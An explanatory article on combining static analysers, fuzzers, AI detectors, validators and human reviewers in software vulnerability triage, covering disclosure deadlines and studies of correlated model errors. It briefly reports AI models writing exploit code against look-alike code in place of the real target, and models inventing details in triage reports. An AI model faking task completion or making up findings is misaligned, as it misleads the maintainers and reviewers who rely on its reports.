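# Layered human and AI review in software vulnerability triage

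## What is vulnerability triage, and who reviews a finding?

Vulnerability triage means deciding what to do about a suspected security flaw in software. Security teams call an unconfirmed claim of such a flaw a finding, and it may come from a tool or a person. The word "triage" comes from emergency medicine, where staff sort patients by urgency because they cannot treat everyone at once. Security teams likewise cannot investigate every finding at once, especially now that anyone can have an AI model write a convincing vulnerability report.

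Several reviewers, some of them automated, usually look at a finding before anyone changes the code. A static analyser inspects source code for flaw patterns without running it. A fuzzer runs the software on huge numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. An AI detector is a language model with tools for opening and searching files, and it reads code for flaws roughly as a human auditor would. A validator is an automated reviewer that only confirms or refutes another system's findings. The human reviewers are a security engineer on the finder's side, the maintainer responsible for the software, and the downstream users who run it or build it into their own products.

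Between them these reviewers have five questions to answer. It is easy to settle one and believe you have settled another, so they are worth keeping apart:

1. Is it real? The code has to misbehave in the way the finding describes.
2. Can an attacker reach it? A real bug in a function that only an administrator can call may give an attacker nothing new.
3. Is it already known? Google pays outsiders for bug reports, and in Google's *Expanding Transparency* the company puts the number of duplicates at 15 times the 2023 level.
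4. How serious is it? Teams usually express the answer as a severity score.
5. Who must act? The person who can repair the code is often neither the person who found the flaw nor the one at risk from it.

### From the first alert to a private report

In this invented example, a small open-source library called libmural turns image files into pixels. Developers use it in their programs so that they don't have to write their own image decoder. Every image file contains its width and height near the start. libmural multiplies the width by the height and by four bytes per pixel, then reserves a block of memory of that size.

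Suppose a file gives its image size as 65,536 pixels wide and 16,385 high. The image needs about 4.3 billion bytes, slightly more than a 32-bit counter can hold, so the counter rolls over like a car's odometer to 262,144, which is enough for exactly one row of pixels. libmural writes the first row into the block and the second row past the end of it, over whatever the program kept there. This is an out-of-bounds write. The program often just crashes, but an attacker who controls what is written and where can sometimes make it run their own code.

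A static analyser raises the first alert. One of its rules matches any place where numbers from a file set the size of a memory block with no check in between. The project's fuzzer has run for months without triggering the problem, because it would have to generate two unusual numbers in the same file. The alert points to a line of code, but nobody has shown that anything goes wrong there, and the alert could easily be wrong. GitHub, the code-hosting company, explains in an account of its own triage system that static analysers are often wrong because the protections that make suspicious code safe take many forms, which are obvious to a human auditor but hard to write down as a pattern.

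In the same week, an AI detector scans the library. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source projects such as Kubernetes, has published a method for this in which the model ranks the source files by how likely they are to contain vulnerabilities, then examines them one at a time. The detector flags the same line and adds a paragraph explaining how the counter rolls over. The harness, the software that gives the model tasks and passes on its output, merges the two alerts into one finding.

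The validator's job is to try to disprove that finding. It searches for a size check that the others missed and finds one in the small command-line tool that ships with libmural, which refuses any image wider than 10,000 pixels. That check doesn't protect other programs that call the library directly, so the validator keeps the finding. It then builds a proof of concept, a small image file containing the two numbers that should cause the crash. The file has to go in through libmural's ordinary interface, and if the library crashes, the flaw is real. According to CNCF, models often take the easier route of writing code that resembles the target and attacking that instead.

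A security engineer then reruns the proof of concept, searches the project's tracker for earlier reports of the same bug, and reads the project's threat model, which describes the attacks its maintainers intend to defend against. libmural's maintainers wrote that the library is also meant for files its users don't trust, so the crash counts as a vulnerability. If the library were meant only for trusted files, the crash would be an ordinary bug. The engineer decides to report it and, under CNCF's guidance, takes personal responsibility for the report's quality, even if another person or an AI tool drafted it.

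### Coordinated disclosure

The engineer now knows about a flaw that an attacker could use, and publishing it immediately would leave users exposed with no fix to install. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainer and publishes it only after a fix or an agreed period, commonly 90 days. The private period is called an embargo. The *CERT Guide to CVD* is a standard handbook on the practice from CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has handled such reports since 1988. A coordinator like CERT/CC may pass information between the parties when the finder can't reach the maintainer or when many vendors share the flaw.

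The deadline exists because a maintainer might otherwise put off a fix indefinitely. People now disagree about how long it should be. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, used to allow 90 days for a fix and then another 30 for users to install it. In November 2026 it dropped the extra 30 days, as Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports, and it will cut the remaining 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic is also shortening its deadlines. The new limits are 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* applies them to reports from 1 January 2027.

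Both organisations argue that an embargo protects users only while nobody else knows about the flaw, and that if one model can find a bug, another can too. Some maintainers go further. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes with some sympathy a message from Jeremy Stanley, who was tempted to assume that others could trivially discover any flaw found with a language model, and to stop working on such flaws under embargo. Vendors, however, told Project Zero that a harsh deadline could push them to fix its bugs before more severe ones from other reporters. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins expects maintainers to burn out and give up.

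Short deadlines seem well justified when the report is good, but much less so when it isn't. A maintainer who spends a week finding out that a report is wrong can't spend that week on other reports. Project Zero concedes something similar. Its policy assumes that a report meets its own standards, such as reproducibility and reachability, and accepts that vendors may treat poor reports differently. So the finder's triage before sending the report matters more when the deadline is shorter.

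### The maintainer, and everyone downstream

libmural's maintainer opens the report and starts again from the beginning. In CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* the job of validating a report belongs to the vendor (here the maintainer) and the coordinator. The finder has no part in it. All the checking by AI detector, validator and engineer happened before that phase, and the maintainer has no particular reason to trust it. The maintainer runs the proof of concept, agrees that the threat model covers it, checks that nobody else reported it last week, and judges how urgent it is.

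The maintainer also writes the fix. The engineer's report suggested a patch that rejects every image wider than 10,000 pixels. This stops the crash but breaks libmural for people who use it to print posters, a use the maintainer knows about. The person who finds a flaw rarely fixes it, mainly because they can spot it by reading one function, but repairing it safely requires knowledge of everything that relies on that function and the authority to publish a release. CNCF's principle is that the code's owner is responsible for the fix. In CERT/CC's scheme, the reporter's role at this stage is to confirm that the fix works.

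Meanwhile, the flaw needs an identifier from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue that identifies each flaw by a year and a number so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) set out who assigns the identifiers. The program authorises several kinds of organisation to do it, including software suppliers, research groups and national response teams, and the one with the most appropriate scope gets the first opportunity. Often that is the supplier. The rules reserve the prefix CVE-1900 for invented examples, so libmural's flaw can be CVE-1900-4127. It gets one identifier although the counter and then the write went wrong, because the write goes wrong only when the counter does.

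A CVE identifier specifies which flaw people are discussing, but it is only partial evidence that the flaw is real. The organisation that assigns it needs "reasonable evidence" that the vulnerability exists, but if it can't reach a clear decision after an honest effort, under the rules it should lean towards assigning one. It can reject the entry later.

When the maintainer publishes the corrected version of libmural, almost nobody is safer yet. A photo-sharing site has a copy of the library in its upload service, a Linux distribution offers it as a package, and a printer manufacturer built it into firmware four years ago and may have forgotten it. In this software supply chain, products contain libraries that contain other libraries, so a flaw in one library is also present in everything built on it. The maintainer cannot install the new version in those products and may not know that they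 exist. As Tim Willis of Project Zero put it in TechRadar's *Google says it will start disclosing security issues much quicker than before*, a flaw is fixed for the end user only once they have downloaded and installed the update.

So each organisation downstream does its own triage. There is little doubt by then that the flaw is real, but each organisation has to check whether an attacker can reach it in its own product. The photo site decodes files from strangers, so it has to update at once. A video game that uses libmural only for its own artwork can wait for the next release. Some tools check whether a program ever calls the vulnerable function, and CNCF recommends using them to lower the priority of updates for flaws that pose no real risk.

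All these products share one identifier because they share the vulnerable code, so a company can look up a single entry to check whether it is affected. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports two counts of CVE entries for 2026 up to mid-November, 100,222 and 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. NIST, the US standards agency, previously aimed to add details such as lists of affected products to every CVE in its National Vulnerability Database, but since April it has done so only for those it considers most important (NIST, 2026). For the rest, companies have to do more themselves to work out who must act.

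### Two ways to stack reviewers

No reviewer in this example is reliable alone. The fuzzer ran for months and found nothing. The static analyser was right about libmural, but the same rule would also have flagged safe code. Engineers combine several unreliable parts so that one can fail without the whole system failing, which they call defence in depth.

Reviewers can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a finding that turns out not to be a vulnerability, and a missed flaw is a real vulnerability that a reviewer fails to flag or wrongly dismisses. False alarms lower precision, the share of the findings passed on that are real. Missed flaws lower recall, the share of the real flaws that a reviewer finds or keeps. Say a library contains ten real flaws, and a scanner reports forty findings, eight of which are real. The scanner has raised 32 false alarms and missed two flaws, so its precision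 is 20 per cent and its recall is 80 per cent.

In one arrangement, several reviewers search the same code independently, and each passes on whatever it finds. These are called parallel detectors. The fuzzer, the static analyser and the AI detector were parallel detectors for libmural, and the fuzzer's failure to report anything did no harm because the other two made up for it. A flaw escapes only if every detector misses it, so adding detectors reduces missed flaws, but it also increases false alarms because each detector adds its own. If the scanner above is paired with a second detector that finds one of the two flaws it missed and raises twelve new false alarms, recall rises to 90 per cent and precision falls to 17 per cent.

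Serial filters are reviewers arranged in sequence, each judging only the findings that the previous one passed on. In GitHub's triage system, a static analyser raises alerts. A language model then collects facts about each alert, with file and line numbers, and checks them against the usual causes of false alarms. A person reads the remaining reports. When that person rejects one, the system records the reason, and the model considers it in similar cases later. A finding survives only if every filter keeps it, so serial filters reduce false alarms but miss more real flaws. Suppose the code has ten real flaws, and eight of the scanner's forty findings are real. A validator discards thirty false alarms and one real flaw, leaving nine findings, seven of them real. Precision rises from 20 to 78 per cent, and recall falls from 80 to 70 per cent.

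That trade is very good for whoever has to read the findings, and it's easy to forget the real flaw that was discarded along with the false alarms. People notice and complain when a false alarm gets past a filter, but a real flaw that the filter discards goes unnoticed unless someone rechecks the discarded findings or an attacker uses it. Had the validator accepted the 10,000-pixel check as good enough, libmural's engineer would never have seen the finding, and the pipeline's precision would have looked exactly as good as before.

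Most working pipelines use both arrangements, running detectors in parallel and then passing their findings through a series of filters. Each arrangement helps only to the extent that its components make different mistakes. If the static analyser and the AI detector miss the same kinds of flaw, running both finds little more than running one. A validator that makes the same error about a function as the detector will confirm the false alarm it was supposed to catch.

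## How much protection does a second reviewer add?

Suppose two detectors search the same code, and each misses 18 per cent of the real flaws. If they miss flaws independently, meaning that when one misses a flaw the other is no more likely than usual to miss it too, then both will miss 18 per cent of 18 per cent, which is 3.24 per cent, or about one flaw in thirty. In practice some flaws are hard for any detector to find, so the true figure can be several times higher.

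### Two detectors in parallel

The correction comes from earlier work on N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions run together and take a majority vote. Engineers hoped this would make critical software safer. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) examined what happens to the vote when some inputs are harder than others. They defined an input's difficulty as the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. If 30 per cent of programmers get an input wrong, two programmers picked at random both get it wrong 9 per cent of the time. When difficulty varies, the average of these squares over all inputs exceeds the square of the average failure rate by the variance of the difficulty. So even if the teams never speak to each other, two versions fail independently only if every input is equally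 hard.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, restates this for two parties that may find different things hard, a builder who writes the code and a verifier who checks it. A flaw escapes if the builder introduces it and the verifier then misses it. The same algebra works for two detectors. Let a(x) be the probability that detector A misses flaw x, and b(x) the probability that detector B misses it. If neither sees the other's answer, both miss that particular flaw with probability a(x) × b(x). Averaging over all flaws (E stands for the average) gives:

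P(both miss) = E[a(x)] × E[b(x)] + Cov(a(x), b(x))

The first term is the naive product of the two miss rates. The covariance is positive if flaws that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, zero if there is no tendency either way, and negative if flaws that are hard for A tend to be easier for B.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 flaws, 100 hard and 900 easy. Each detector misses 90 per cent of the hard flaws and 10 per cent of the easy ones.

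| | Flaws | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 100 | 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Easy | 900 | 90 | 90 | 9 |
| All | 1,000 | 180 | 180 | 90 |

Each detector misses 18 per cent, as before, but together they miss 9 per cent rather than 3.24. The covariance accounts for the difference of 5.76 percentage points. The whole effect comes from mixing hard flaws with easy ones, as the detectors don't influence each other here.

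The second detector is well worth having because it halves the number of missed flaws. A third only reduces that number from 90 to 74, because most of the remaining flaws are hard to detect. It would take eleven such detectors to get below the 3.24 per cent calculated for two by multiplying their miss rates.

Ghanem proposes measuring the problem with a coincident-failure ratio, the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate that independence would predict. In the example it is 9 divided by 3.24, or about 2.8. Dividing detector B's miss rate on the flaws that A missed (50 per cent) by its miss rate on all flaws (18 per cent) gives the same ratio. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a ratio below 1 means that the detectors complement each other. For example, suppose half the flaws are memory errors and half are logic errors. A misses 30 per cent of the memory errors and 10 per cent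 of the logic errors, and B does the reverse. Each misses 20 per cent overall, but both miss only 3 per cent, compared with the 4 per cent that independence would predict.

To estimate the ratio, a team must run both reviewers on a set of known flaws, and Ghanem recommends measuring again whenever a model changes. The ratio depends heavily on which flaws the team chooses. With only the easy flaws from the table, each detector would miss 10 per cent and both would miss 1 per cent, a ratio of 1. A team that tests its reviewers only on textbook bugs could therefore conclude that they are independent and be badly wrong about the flaws it most needs to catch.

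### Two filters in a row

Serial filters need a separate calculation, because a real flaw now has to get past every reviewer. Take 1,000 findings, of which 100 are real, and a filter that keeps 95 per cent of the real ones and 10 per cent of the false ones. It passes on 95 real flaws and 90 false alarms, so precision rises from 10 per cent to 51 per cent. What a second filter of the same quality adds depends on which mistakes it makes:

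| | Real flaws left | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| Two filters, independent mistakes | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| Two filters, the second passes half the false alarms that fooled the first | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Two identical filters | 95 | 90 | 51% |

In the third row, the second filter could still pass only 10 per cent of all false findings when tested alone, so its own score would not show a problem. But the person reading the output would have five times as many false alarms to check as in the second row.

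Adding an identical filter doesn't improve precision, but it doesn't lose any more real flaws either. This matters in a long chain, where independent losses accumulate. Four filters that each keep 95 per cent of the real flaws will together keep only 81 per cent if their losses are independent, but 95 per cent if they all discard the same flaws.

Correlation harms the two arrangements in different ways. With parallel detectors, shared blind spots reduce recall, while shared false alarms do less damage because the harness can merge them. In a chain of filters, recall is better if the filters all drop the same real flaws. Precision is better if they disagree about false alarms, because a false alarm survives only if every filter passes it. A team can't easily get a filter that disagrees with the others about false alarms but agrees with them about real flaws. A filter that differs from the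 others will usually also dismiss some real flaws that they kept, and the team should count those before deciding that the gain in precision is worthwhile.

This also assumes that each reviewer reaches its own conclusion. A reviewer that defers to the previous tool's claims adds even less protection.

### How correlated are the mistakes in practice?

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more. Six never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99 per cent of the tests. But two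 or more programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight of the 27 failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar", as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's model.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of the students. They used 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 admission tests. On the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if the failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. The specification refers to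 the smallest circle that contains three points, but these programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

Ron and colleagues still consider the approach useful, because a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. That drop somewhat overstates the benefit of voting. One program failed 10,469 tests, which accounts for more than half of the starting average, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program. The worst trios still failed 419 tests, because at least two of their three programs failed each of those tests.

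In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. They discarded the programs that failed three basic tests and had groups of the remaining programs vote. Groups of three achieved 0.43 of the improvement over a single program that independent failures would have allowed. Groups of five achieved 0.44, so two extra voters barely changed the proportion. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the figures were 0.27 and 0.24. Voting among five raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 per cent. The strongest pair of models reached 97 per cent, slightly below the best single model's 98 per cent.

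The overlap was also worse on edge cases, meaning inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. This is bad for security because attackers look for such inputs, like the oversized image in the libmural example.

However, Nogueira and colleagues tested generated programs, not reviewers, so the 0.44 figure does not measure the value of a second vulnerability detector. A model may well write a bug and then recognise it when asked to review the code. On the other hand, contest problems are tidier than real code bases, with precise specifications and one correct behaviour, and Nogueira and colleagues regard them as a best case for independence.

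In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that more accurate language models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model's answers on two sets of multiple-choice questions with those of models in the same group from other developers. Good models often agree because they are usually right (two independent models with 90 per cent accuracy would both be right on 81 per cent of questions), so the researchers used a measure of similarity that subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

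Goel and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models' answers, which is closer to what a validator does. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. In a chain of filters, a validator would then be especially likely to pass a false alarm from a detector that makes mistakes similar to its own.

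Nogueira and colleagues' results point the other way on capability. In their data the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, and it was the weak models that resembled one another. The studies used different tasks and different measures, and neither covered the strongest models of late 2026, so I wouldn't

 assume that better models will bring either more independence or less.

### Ensembles that did find more flaws

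Correlated mistakes limit what a second model adds, but two studies of vulnerability detection still found gains from combining models. In *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 to 15 billion parameters to classify functions as vulnerable or safe. On one dataset the models had nearly the same F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall), about 61 per cent, but they were right about different functions. Combining them improved detection.

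However, on datasets where vulnerable functions are rare, as they are in most real code, boosting was the only one of the three standard ways of combining models that helped. Boosting trains models one after another, giving more weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong. It may have worked because this pushes the models towards different mistakes instead of leaving this to chance.

In *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities*, Zibaeirad (2025) combined ten open models without extra training and tested them on Linux kernel code from before and after developers fixed known vulnerabilities. The ensemble was 10 to 12 per cent more accurate than the average model, and its recall was 18 per cent higher for flaws that involved several files.

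The average model is an easy standard to beat, however. In one set of tests, the ensemble called code vulnerable only if 70 per cent of the models agreed. It recognised 179 vulnerable samples and correctly cleared 136 patched ones. Seven of the ten models each recognised more vulnerable samples on their own. The ensemble was right on 315 samples in total, compared with 320 for the best single model, Gemma2-27b. Llama3-8b recognised 286 vulnerable samples but cleared only 17 patched ones, evidently because it called nearly everything vulnerable.

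The agreement threshold explains much of this. The models work as parallel detectors when one vote is enough to raise an alert, and as a chain of filters when the vote must be unanimous. A threshold of 70 per cent is closer to unanimity, so it cuts false alarms but also loses real flaws. Zibaeirad gives the example of CVE-2009-0747, a kernel flaw that only two of the ten models spotted and that any majority rule would therefore discard.

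### A different vendor, method or specification

The easiest way for a team to get a second reviewer that makes different mistakes from the first is to buy a model from another vendor. Pipelines that run the detector and validator on different models rely on this approach. Ghanem argues that switching vendors makes less difference than it seems to, because vendors train on much of the same public code and sometimes build on the same base models.

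The measurements suggest that a second reviewer adds a moderate amount of protection. Mixing models raised Nogueira and colleagues' figure for groups of five from 0.24 to 0.44, a much larger increase than mixing programming languages or prompts produced. But when Ron and colleagues compared programs by different coding agents, they found 158 pairs in which both programs had failures, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs failed exactly the same tests.

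A different method, such as fuzzing, adds more protection than a second language model because it doesn't depend on which code looks normal to a model. libmural's fuzzer missed the flaw for a reason that didn't affect whether a model could spot it by reading the code. Ghanem prefers such tools to a second model wherever they apply. This seems right, although the argument rests on how the tools work rather than on a measured ratio.

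A fuzzer that looks for crashes won't notice a page that shows one customer another customer's invoices. Its miss rate for that class of flaw is close to 100 per cent, so it adds little protection there as a second reviewer, even if its errors are independent of the first reviewer's.

The invoice flaw also shows why a team may need a specification that states what the software should do and isn't derived from the code. Zietsman (2026) argues that without one, AI review of AI-written code is circular. The reviewer can notice that the code contradicts itself or departs from familiar patterns. But if the code consistently does the wrong thing, the reviewer has nothing to compare it with. A reviewer from another vendor has the same problem, because it sees the same code and also lacks a specification.

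Zietsman tested this on short functions with planted bugs. Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run, so a reviewer doesn't need a specification for everything. The next five functions broke conventions of particular fields, such as insurance and bond pricing. At first the code comments stated these conventions, which Zietsman realised amounted to giving the reviewer a specification. With neutral comments, Claude still caught three of the bugs every time, but it missed the bond-pricing bug in all five runs.

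A final round used four reviewing tools, two of which came from different vendors but ran on Anthropic models. One function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini flagged the error in all five runs. Claude missed it every time, and its output presented the swapped values as the official rule. A model from another vendor can therefore help a lot, but all four tools missed a violation of a medical coding rule in every run.

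Test scenarios written from the correct rules caught every bug in all three rounds. The comparison is unfair, as Zietsman acknowledges, because the scenarios targeted bugs whose location was already known, and the results are directional at best. The argument is also weaker for memory errors than for access rules, because writing past the end of a block of memory is wrong in any program, while deciding which employees may read an invoice requires knowledge of the business.

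The threat model in the libmural example is a specification of this kind, and every reviewer shares it. If the maintainers had wrongly written that libmural opens only trusted files, the validator and the engineer could both have dismissed the finding for the same reason, and a third reviewer with the same document would probably have agreed.

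## Can a language model dismiss a scanner's false alarms without losing real flaws?

A language model can dismiss most of a static analyser's false alarms, but in most tests published in 2025 and 2026 it also dismissed some real flaws. The share of real flaws it dismissed ranged from none to two-thirds. Studies tend to emphasise how many false alarms the model removed, so a team that wants such a filter has to look for the number of real flaws it dismissed.

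### Why scanners raise false alarms

This C program prints the name of a month whose number comes from a stranger:

```c
const char *names[12] = { "January", /* ... */ "December" };

void print_month(int m) {
    puts(names[m - 1]);        /* alarm: index may be out of range */
}

void handle_request(const char *input) {
    int m = atoi(input);       /* turns the stranger's text into a number */
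    if (m >= 1 && m <= 12)
        print_month(m);
}
```

A number such as 500 would make `print_month` read memory far outside the list. An analyser that follows the number from `atoi` to `names[m - 1]`, but ignores the conditions on the way, raises an alarm. The alarm is false because `handle_request` passes on only numbers from 1 to 12.

Some analysers track such conditions. But the number of possible paths through a program multiplies with every branch, so tools for millions of lines of code have to approximate. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes their makers' goal as finding every issue, even if that means raising false alarms, and proposes a sensitivity setting for users who want a different balance.

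Dismissing an alarm is harder than confirming it. A reviewer can confirm an alarm with one input that triggers the error, but to dismiss it must rule out every input and every path to the flagged line, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*. For example, if another file also calls `print_month` without checking the number first, the alarm is correct.

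### What the model receives and what it returns

*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) puts everything the model needs into one prompt. The prompt starts with the alert, which gives the type of flaw, the analyser's message and the location. Next comes the data-flow path, which traces untrusted data from where it enters the program to where it could do harm. For the month program, that path runs from `atoi(input)` through the function call to `names[m - 1]`. ZeroFalse adds notes on what happens to the data at each step, along with code from the functions on the path, which would include the check on `m`. It also adds 10 to 20 rules for that type of flaw, some of them about operations that people often mistake for protection.

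The model can't look anything else up. It returns a verdict in a fixed format, with a confidence of high, medium or low, with "low" reserved for cases where key facts are missing. On alerts from real projects, the extra material raised GPT-5's F1 score for recognising false alarms from 0.62 with a basic prompt to 0.96 with the full one.

An agent can retrieve information that the prompt leaves out. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared three agent frameworks (Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent), which are programs that let a model work in steps with tools. They ran each framework with the same three models and asked for a verdict on each alert. The agents could read the project's code, but the researchers disabled web browsing where possible to keep them from finding the answers online.

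For 256 false alarms that SWE-agent recognised and a plain prompt didn't, the agent took a median of 11 steps, and in about half the cases it read a file other than the flagged one. In one case, the code seemed to fall back on a weak encryption mode, but the agent opened a configuration file that set a stronger one.

Letting the model choose which files to read worked better than giving it the files all at once. On 50 alerts from C and C++ projects, SWE-agent recognised 21 of the 22 false alarms. When Xiong and Zhang put the files the agent had opened into a single prompt, the model recognised only eight. The agent apparently benefits from reading something, working out what is still missing and looking again.

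### GitHub's Taskflow Agent

GitHub splits triage into smaller tasks because its models tended to skip steps when given one long list of instructions. Its Taskflow Agent has mostly triaged alerts about GitHub Actions, the scripts that projects use to test and publish their code automatically. Such a script is dangerous if a stranger can get their own text or code to run with the project's privileges.

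One task records which events start the script, what permissions and secrets it uses, and whether the project has disabled it. The next finds where outside text enters and whether anything cleans it first. Another looks for scripts that call this one, since the callers may run with more privileges. Each task starts with an empty context and writes its notes to a database, citing a file and line number as evidence. Later tasks check the notes for gaps, write a report from them without new analysis, and check the report.

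Ordinary software now does as much of this work as it can. GitHub made that change after the model sometimes listed only some of the events that start a script, or gave contradictory answers about privileges.

The agent dismisses incomplete or inconsistent reports because gaps often mean that the model made something up. This keeps invented flaws from reaching human reviewers, but the agent can also dismiss a real flaw because the model failed to fill in a section.

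The agent doesn't run the code or build an exploit, so a person has to verify the remaining reports using the code references. GitHub's researchers review all output before they send anything to a maintainer. The reviewer has more to decide for JavaScript alerts, because the prompts are written to get reasons why an attacker could or couldn't exploit the code, and alerts that look false are labeled rather than removed.

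GitHub credits the system with finding about 30 real vulnerabilities in its first months. *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes a later version that works without a static analyser. In one task, it suggests what kinds of flaw each part of a program might have, and in another, it audits those suggestions as unverified alerts. GitHub has reported more than 80 vulnerabilities found by this version. One was in the chat program Rocket.Chat, which accepted any password because the code never waited for the result of the password check.

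These results show that the agent finds flaws worth reporting, but its recall is unknown from them because GitHub doesn't report how many of the dismissed alerts were real. GitHub warns that a second run on the same code can produce entirely different results, which suggests that a single run can miss many flaws.

### How many real flaws the filters lost

Measuring how many real flaws a model dismisses requires alarms already known to be real or false. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses alarms from Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies. Tencent's own static analyser had raised them on its advertising software, and developers had reviewed them as part of their normal work. A second person rechecks every alarm that the first reviewer dismisses. Each review takes about 10 minutes, so an alarm takes 10 to 20 minutes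 in total.

The dataset contains 433 alarms, 328 of them false and 105 real. They cover null pointers (references that point to nothing), access outside an array and division by zero, which are not always security flaws.

The researchers tried six techniques, each with four models. With a plain prompt, the models removed between 26 and 52 per cent of the false alarms and dismissed between 16 and 38 per cent of the real bugs. Three other techniques added worked examples, descriptions of the bug type or an instruction to reason step by step. The last two combined a model with static analysis.

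The better hybrid, LLM4PFA, first uses static analysis to find the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the suspicious line. The language model then checks whether they can all hold at once. LLM4PFA removed 94 to 98 per cent of the false alarms, depending on the model. Its recall, which Du and colleagues call high, was between 0.75 and 0.88, so it also dismissed roughly 13 to 26 of the 105 real bugs.

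That falls short of the 90 per cent recall that, according to the study, companies expect. Only two of the 24 combinations of technique and model reached 90 per cent, and both removed only about a quarter of the false alarms.

LLM4PFA removed 98 per cent of false alarms with GPT-4o and 94 per cent with Claude Opus 4, a difference of about 13 false alarms. With GPT-4o, however, it also lost about 13 more real bugs, or about one for every extra false alarm removed.

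Xiong and Zhang found heavier losses of real flaws on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, about half of which contain a deliberate flaw. Four static analysers together flagged 98.3 per cent of the safe programs. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 cut this to 6.3 per cent, the best result in the comparison. On the vulnerable programs, the same agent dismissed 314 of 1,411 (22 per cent) as false alarms.

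The share of real flaws the agent dismissed varied widely by type. It dismissed only 1 per cent of the SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker slip commands into a database query, but 77 per cent of the weak encryption flaws and 85 per cent of the weak hashing flaws. The agent can trace untrusted input into a query by reading the code, but judging an algorithm requires outside knowledge and some idea of what the algorithm protects. A few of these dismissals may be defensible, since a weak hash does little harm if it only detects accidental file damage, but the benchmark scores them all as errors.

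The study also included 50 alerts sampled from Vul4J, a collection of known flaws in real Java projects. On this sample, OpenHands with GPT-5 identified 93.3 per cent of false alarms, the study's headline figure for real projects. The published percentages work out to 28 of 30 false alarms removed, but also 12 of 18 real flaws (two-thirds) dismissed. Two alerts appear to be missing from the results.

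GPT-5 did far better in *ZeroFalse*. Iranmanesh and colleagues tested it on OpenVuln, their set of 58 alerts from seven real projects, and it removed 32 of 35 false alarms without dismissing any of the 23 real flaws. The recall of 0.914 they report is the share of false alarms removed. Recall in the usual sense, the share of real flaws kept, was 100 per cent.

| Filter | Test set | False alarms removed | Real flaws dismissed |
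|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PFA, Claude Opus 4 | Tencent | about 308 of 328 | about 13 of 105 |
| LLM4PFA, GPT-4o | Tencent | about 321 of 328 | about 26 of 105 |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | OWASP Benchmark | about 1,220 of 1,303 | 314 of 1,411 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | Vul4J sample | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek Chat | Vul4J sample | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | Recent C and C++ projects | 21 of 22 | 1 of 28 |
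| ZeroFalse, GPT-5 | OpenVuln | 32 of 35 | 0 of 23 |
| ZeroFalse, gpt-oss-20b | OpenVuln | 33 of 35 | 5 of 23 |

GPT-5 lost two-thirds of the real flaws in one study and none in the other, which may be because the studies used different prompts and different definitions of "real". In OpenVuln, an alert counts as real if it matches a flaw that the project publicly acknowledged and fixed. Only two of the 19 real alerts in the Vul4J sample matched such a fix. One of the researchers judged the other 17 by hand, and some may be minor or debatable problems that a model could reasonably dismiss. In OpenVuln, by contrast, a real flaw that nobody has reported yet would probably count as a false alarm.

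### Do the test sets resemble real code?

Twenty-three real flaws are too few to establish that a filter is safe. Even if the flaws were unrelated, a filter that loses one real flaw in ten would still keep all 23 about once in eleven attempts. The flaws are not all unrelated, because 11 of them come from a single project. Two other projects supply 29 of the 35 false alarms and no real flaws, so a model could score well by correctly handling the coding patterns of a few projects.

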